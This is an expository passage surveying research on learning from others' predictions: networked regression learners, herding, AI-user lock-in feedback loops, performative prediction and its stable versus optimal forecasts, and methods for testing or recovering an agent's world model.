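Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025), in *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, study learners that see only some of the relevant variables, plus the predictions of certain earlier learners. Each fits a linear regression to past cases with known outcomes. For example, let the outcome y and a variable u be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let v = y − u, so that y = u + v. The first learner sees only u, which is independent of y, so it always predicts 0. The second learner sees v and the first learner's prediction. Its best forecast is v/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. A third learner that sees u and the second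 learner's forecast can recover y exactly by adding u to twice the forecast.

The chain succeeds because u appears again after v. Kearns and colleagues prove that if any M consecutive learners in a chain of length D together see all the variables, the last learner's error exceeds that of the best linear model by at most an amount proportional to M/√D. Adding learners without lengthening the chains may not help. For any limit D on chain length, some problems have a perfect linear solution, but no learner that sees only one variable gets its error below 1/(D + 1), however large the network.

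### Counting the same evidence twice

People in the standard model know when others are copying. Someone who mistook ten identical choices for ten independent signals would put the odds in favor of that choice at about 4,800 to 1, when the evidence may support only 5.4 to 1. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Aislinn Bohren in which people who greatly underestimate how often others copy can become certain of the wrong option. New evidence is then much less likely to break the herd.

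*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) applies this idea to people who consult an AI system that learns from their opinions. In the paper's model, N − 1 users and one system estimate an unknown number, and each takes a new noisy measurement at every step. Each user's reported belief combines the user's own measurements with the system's latest report. The system's report combines its own measurements with all the users' reports. Each side treats the other's reports as independent evidence, although they already incorporate its own earlier reports.

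Let λ₁ be the system's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the system. A trust of 0.1 means counting a report at a tenth of its stated precision. The group becomes confident of a false value if

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

Each time the evidence already in circulation passes from the users to the system and back, its total weight is multiplied by the left side. With 100 users and a trust of 0.2 in each direction, this factor is 4, so after five round trips an early measurement counts about a thousand times. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so they cannot correct the errors in the first few. With a trust of 0.05, the factor is 0.25, the repeated evidence loses weight on each trip, and the reports converge to the truth. The threshold for 100 users is a trust of 0.1 in each direction. In each of 15 simulated runs with a factor of 1.1, the group settled on a false value. Users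 who ignored the system and averaged their own measurements would still converge to the truth.

This condition is harder to meet than it looks. If the system averages the opinions of its 100 users, it gives each a weight of 0.01, and the factor equals λ₂. Lock-in then occurs only if users trust the system's reports more than their own measurements of the same stated precision. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows, and that fact-checking could also prevent lock-in, as could knowledge the system gains independently of its users.

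Their first empirical test used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debate forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" that had seen the group's opinions, then revised their own. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on all four topics converged near 0.1 or 0.9. But the prompts described the authority as an expert and required an "unambiguous stance", which may explain why the final opinions were so extreme. The simulation also introduced no new evidence that could have corrected a false belief.

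The second test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. The trend in diversity turned significantly downward at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. A separate analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users, with controls for other influences, estimated that new versions had a negative effect on all six measures of diversity. Only two of these estimates were significant, and the estimate for the main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

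Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, since something else may have changed on the same dates. A loss of diversity would not show that beliefs had become false, because opinions also converge when everyone learns the truth.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that the effect of an AI system that averages people's beliefs depends on how fast the system updates. In the paper's model, each person receives one signal at the start, then repeatedly averages the beliefs of those they listen to with the system's output. Everyone ends up agreeing, but people with many listeners usually have too much influence on the result. If the designer knew who listened to whom, the system could correct this by giving more weight to neglected groups.

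Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the designer knows this only roughly. If the system updates slowly enough, some range of weights improves the consensus in every network the designer considers possible. If it updates too fast, no such range exists, because the system mostly averages beliefs it has just influenced. Separate systems for particular topics or communities improve learning even when they update fast. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

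### When the prediction changes the outcome

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call predictions "performative" when they influence what they predict. A prediction is performatively stable if it is the best prediction for the outcomes that follow from publishing it, so retraining the model on those outcomes would produce the same prediction.

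Suppose an analyst forecasts how many cents a share price will change, and traders act on the forecast. The actual change averages 10 cents plus half the forecast. If the analyst first forecasts 0, the price rises by 10 cents on average, so the next forecast is 10. That leads to an average rise of 15 cents, and so on. The forecasts approach 20, where the forecast equals the average outcome, and each new forecast halves the remaining distance. The table shows what happens with other responses.

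| Response to the forecast | Successive forecasts | Stable forecast | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 20 | Converges |
| 1.5 | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | −20 | Grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | 6.67 | Converges |
| −1.5 | 0, 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25 | 4 | Swings ever more widely |

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable prediction if

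ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the distribution of outcomes moves when the prediction changes by one unit. The loss function, which scores errors, has a curvature of at least γ, and its slope changes by at most β when either the prediction or the outcome changes by one unit. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable prediction by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be less than 1. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the same condition.

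Without such limits, a stable prediction may not exist. Suppose the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that retraining can converge in more cases when it also uses older data. With a response of −1.5, an analyst who forecasts the average of the last two rounds' outcomes produces 0, 10, 2.5, 0.6, 7.7 and 3.8, and the forecasts converge to 4. With a response of +1.5, the same method still diverges.

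Retraining takes so many rounds because it treats each batch of outcomes as if it would have occurred under any forecast. Its result resembles a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which a false model fits the data that acting on it produces. An analyst who allowed for a linear response to the forecast could need fewer rounds. Forecasts of 0 and 10 lead to average changes of 10 and 15, which implies that the average change rises by 0.5 for each unit of the forecast, so apart from noise the analyst could forecast 20 in the third round.

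Long before machine learning, social scientists debated whether a public forecast could be accurate if people reacted to it. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that accurate public predictions can exist. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find such predictions efficiently, even if outcomes jump when the prediction changes slightly. The method may have to randomize among predictions, and it guarantees that the predictions match outcomes on average across a chosen set of tests.

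### Why a stable prediction may not be the best one

A stable prediction beats every alternative on the outcomes that it produces itself. But an alternative would have produced different outcomes. Let Loss(q; p) be the average loss of prediction q on the outcomes that follow from publishing p. The two standards are

- p is stable if Loss(p; p) ≤ Loss(q; p) for every q
- p is optimal if Loss(p; p) ≤ Loss(q; q) for every q

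The analyst's forecast of 20 meets both standards if the noise in the price is always the same. The standards can conflict when a prediction also affects how predictable the outcome is. Suppose an event has probability 0.1 + 0.8p after a forecaster publishes the probability p. The only stable prediction is 0.5, and retraining converges to it because the response, 0.8, is less than 1. The table shows this process for a forecaster who starts by predicting 1.

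| Published probability | Actual probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.154 |
| 0.82 | 0.756 | 0.189 |
| 0.756 | 0.705 | 0.211 |
| 0.5 (limit) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Every retraining brings the published probability closer to the actual one, yet the average error grows. At 0.5 the forecast matches the actual probability, but the event has become as unpredictable as a fair coin flip. No other prediction has a larger average error on the outcomes it produces. A forecaster who looked only at data collected at 0.5 would find no prediction that fit better. As with other off-path errors, the forecaster would have to publish a different prediction to discover that the average error can be smaller.

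*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), by Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, gives a family of problems in which retraining converges to the worst possible prediction whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal predictions are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the outcome. A stable prediction is therefore close to optimal when the response is weak (ε close to zero).

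Perdomo's 2025 paper has a starker example, in which an event's probability is p + 0.01 if the published prediction p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 otherwise. No single prediction is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, and passes every test that treats nearly equal predictions alike. But the forecaster's average squared error is about 0.25, compared with 0.01 for always predicting 0 or always predicting 1.

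These examples also show a problem with making accuracy the goal, since a forecaster can improve its score by making events easier to predict. Perdomo recommends choosing a loss function that reflects what people want from the prediction. Suppose a bank's default rate averages 10 per cent plus half the predicted rate. A prediction of 20 per cent is stable and exactly right. A prediction of 0 would be wrong by ten percentage points but would lead to half as many defaults as the first.

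## Testing whether an agent's model is accurate

An agent's prediction record covers only what the agent has done, even when the record is perfect, as it is for the bank and for the agent that presses only the left button. To check the whole model, a tester therefore needs evidence that the agent would not produce on its own.

An inaccurate model can also score well if the test is easy. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each network predicted a ride's next turn from its origin, destination and turns so far. The most accurate network chose a legal turn 99 per cent of the time, but even a random guess is sometimes legal. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), networks trained in four different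 ways all scored 100 per cent on this test, although some had learned more accurate street maps than others.

### What an outside tester can do

The most direct test is to make the agent take an action it avoids. Suppose H1 is true in the lamp example, so the right button works with probability 0.8, but the agent's forecast is 0.5. If the tester records that forecast and then makes the agent press right, the results of about 24 presses will typically favor 0.8 over 0.5 by 100 to one. The tester should switch off the agent's learning or test a copy, because the agent would otherwise correct its forecast during the test. Two presses that light the lamp would raise it to 0.76.

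Forcing an action could wreck the machine from the earlier example. It is safer to score the agent's model on a history that someone else produced, which a tester can do because the agent's policy cancels out of Bayes' rule. This works only if the other person's choices depended on nothing outside the recorded history. If an engineer pressed the right button only when she could hear that the wiring was sound, her log would make the button look more reliable than it is.

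A tester can also track how much the agent's actions still vary, for example by calculating the advertiser's slope precision.

| Test | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing an action | The dogmatic prior's belief that any departure ends all reward, which one later reward refutes | A petrol station owner's belief about a long price cut, if the tester forces only a short one |
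| Using another policy's data | A false forecast for the machine's new setting, if someone has tried that setting elsewhere | Errors about actions that neither agent took |
| Tracking variation | Beliefs that the agent has little evidence for | A false belief held with certainty from the start, such as the overconfident advertiser's intercept |

Forced actions are a poor test of an embedded agent's beliefs about its twin. The agent may believe that if it chose to defect, its twin would defect too. If a tester forces the agent to defect and its twin still cooperates, this does not contradict the belief, because the agent did not choose to defect.

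### What a failed test shows

Vafa and colleagues tested the taxi networks with forced actions. When they replaced some of a network's turns with random legal turns, or with the legal turn it ranked lowest, its performance fell. Networks trained on random walks performed better after these replacements than those trained on near-shortest routes, probably because random walks include many turns that an efficient driver would never take. Vafa and colleagues concluded that even their best network was far from having the true street map.

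In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of the network trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion. When they forced it to take its lowest-ranked legal turn 75 per cent of the time, it made an illegal move on 25.6 per cent of rides, but its internal map was largely accurate. To test the map, they activated the network's representation of an intersection, fed in a turn, and checked which intersection's representation grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent.

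The network made illegal moves mainly because its internal signal for the taxi's current position became weak. This happened late in long rides when the taxi was still far from its destination, a situation that almost never occurred in training. Strengthening the signal made illegal moves much less likely. A single forced turn did no more damage than an ordinary one, but repeated forced turns kept moving the taxi away from its destination.

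The detour test therefore correctly showed that the network was unreliable on such rides, but not whether its map was wrong or it had failed to use an accurate one. A tester who couldn't inspect the network's internals could still learn more by varying the length of the ride and the number of forced turns separately.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

A tester can also infer what an agent knows from the goals it chooses to pursue. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at enough long tasks, its choices reveal how its environment works, even if nobody designed it to have a model.

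The environment is assumed to have finitely many states, which the agent can observe, and at least two actions. The probability of reaching each next state is fixed and depends only on the current state and the action. The agent can also get from any state to any other, so it can't be permanently trapped.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent does not randomize, and for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate p̂ of any transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

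|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

In the lamp example, suppose the right button works with probability 0.8 and the lamp goes dark before each press. The tester offers the agent a choice between two goals for ten presses of the right button: the lamp lights at most k times, or it lights more than k times. The agent must first press left to choose "at most k" or right to choose "more than k", and this press does not count towards the ten. The tester repeats the question for each k and notes where the agent's choice changes.

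| k | Chance of at most k lit presses | Chance of more than k | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than k |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | More than k |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | More than k |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most k |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | At most k |

An optimal agent switches at k = 8, so the estimate is 8/10, or 0.8. The exact match is partly luck, since ten presses can only give estimates in steps of 0.1. The tester only needs to see the agent's first action each time, so the agent never has to carry out the ten presses.

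If the agent has a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose the worse goal when that goal is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. In the table, this happens only at k = 8, so the agent switches at 8 or 9, and the estimate is 0.8 or 0.9. Each counted press requires two subgoals and the initial signal requires one, so the depth is 21 and the theorem allows an error of up to 0.18. With 1,000 presses, the limit falls to 0.018. Even an agent with a high failure rate must therefore encode accurate probabilities if it maintains that rate on long enough goals.

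Rare events are an exception. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a fault, the chance of no fault in 100 attempts is about 90 per cent. In a 100-attempt test, an optimal agent would make the same choices as if faults were impossible, so the estimated chance of a fault would be zero. The error is only 0.001, but it could matter a great deal if the fault were a disaster.

### Experiments with imperfect agents

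Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned a model from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions, then used it to plan. The procedure used only the agents' choices. The table gives the error in the recovered probabilities, averaged over ten agents for each amount of data.

| Steps of training data | Maximum goal depth 10 | Maximum goal depth 50 | Maximum goal depth 600 |
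|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped little when the agent had only 500 steps of data, about five for each combination of state and action. With longer goals, the procedure recovered the agent's own model more precisely, but that model was wrong. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the average error was still low for those with enough data. All the agents had an explicit model from the start, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model, but does not show that agents trained without one will acquire one.

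### Why competence at one task is not enough

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. If its goal is to light the lamp on the next press, it presses left whether the left and right buttons' chances of lighting it are 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.5 and 0.4. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal for every immediate goal, its choices can't be used to narrow the range of any single transition probability. For example, if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were. The ten-press goals avoid this problem because the better choice depends on the probability itself.

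The theorem is consistent with the earlier results on agents that are wrong about untried actions, because it assumes competence at goals that involve those actions. The agent that gives H1 and H2 equal weight does perfectly well when it presses only left. In the ten-press test for the right button, it would switch at k = 5, where its chosen goal has a 3 per cent chance of success and the other has 97 per cent. The theorem therefore does not apply to this agent, because it is not competent at these goals.

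The test is still useful for such an agent if we assume it plans well according to its own beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure then recovers the agent's subjective model. Here it would give 0.5 for the right button, which the tester could compare with the true value. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) also assumes that a world model guides the agent, and derives limits on how well past behavior can predict what the agent will do in a new environment.

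Without that assumption, bad choices could come from false beliefs or from bad planning. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behavior would count as competent.

One way to test an agent's model is to check one transition at a time and certify only those where the agent's choices fit the true probability. An agent in a 625-state maze reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions. It often got stuck in loops when its task was to fetch a pen and write on paper, both at uncertified transitions. The tester must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it, so this method works for auditing an agent in a known environment but not for using the agent to learn about an unknown one.

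*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, provided their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two goals would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The theorem also holds when the agent cannot fully observe the state, but only if the goals refer to the true state, so the agent may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to observations, even an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if agents also had to achieve their goals quickly, because the proof sets no time limit.

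### Models that no interaction can tell apart

An agent can pass every possible test, predicting correctly for every course of action, and still be wrong about what produces its observations. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) distinguishes an agent's interface, which gives the probabilities of its observations for every sequence of actions, from a world model, which adds hidden states that generate those observations. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a brain in a vat receives signals from a computer and cannot tell that it has no body.

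For example, suppose the right button lights the lamp with probability 0.8 on every press, independently of the past. Ann's model contains only this. Bob thinks the wiring is strong or weak with equal probability on each press, and that the lamp lights with probability 1 when the wiring is strong and 0.6 when it is weak. Carol has the same theory with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. All three assign the same probability to every sequence of results, so no series of presses can show which of them is right.

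Simplifying their models does not remove the disagreement. Bisimulation, a standard method, merges hidden states that behave identically. Bob's strong and weak states behave differently, and so do Carol's, so the method leaves both models unchanged. Rosas and colleagues show that some interfaces have even smaller descriptions if hidden states can have negative "probabilities". These descriptions give correct probabilities for all observations, but nobody could simulate their hidden states, because an event cannot happen with negative probability.

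The three models do agree on what can be predicted from past observations. Bob cannot see the wiring or infer anything about its next state from earlier presses, so he always treats strong and weak as equally likely and forecasts 0.8. If he keeps track only of what he can learn from his observations, his model reduces to Ann's.

Rosas and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They treat two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions for every future course of action. The resulting model, the ε-transducer, is the smallest that uses only information from the past, and every other model of that kind reduces to it.

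This is useful for building simulated environments to test AI systems. A simulation only has to reproduce the system's interface to be indistinguishable from the real environment, however capable the system is. But it also limits what a tester can learn, because actions and observations can at best confirm that an agent's predictions match those of the ε-transducer.

Looking inside the agent, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi network, might show whether it has Bob's theory or Carol's, but not whether the wiring really has two states. A voltmeter might show that, because it would add a new observation to the interface, and the three models could then make different predictions.
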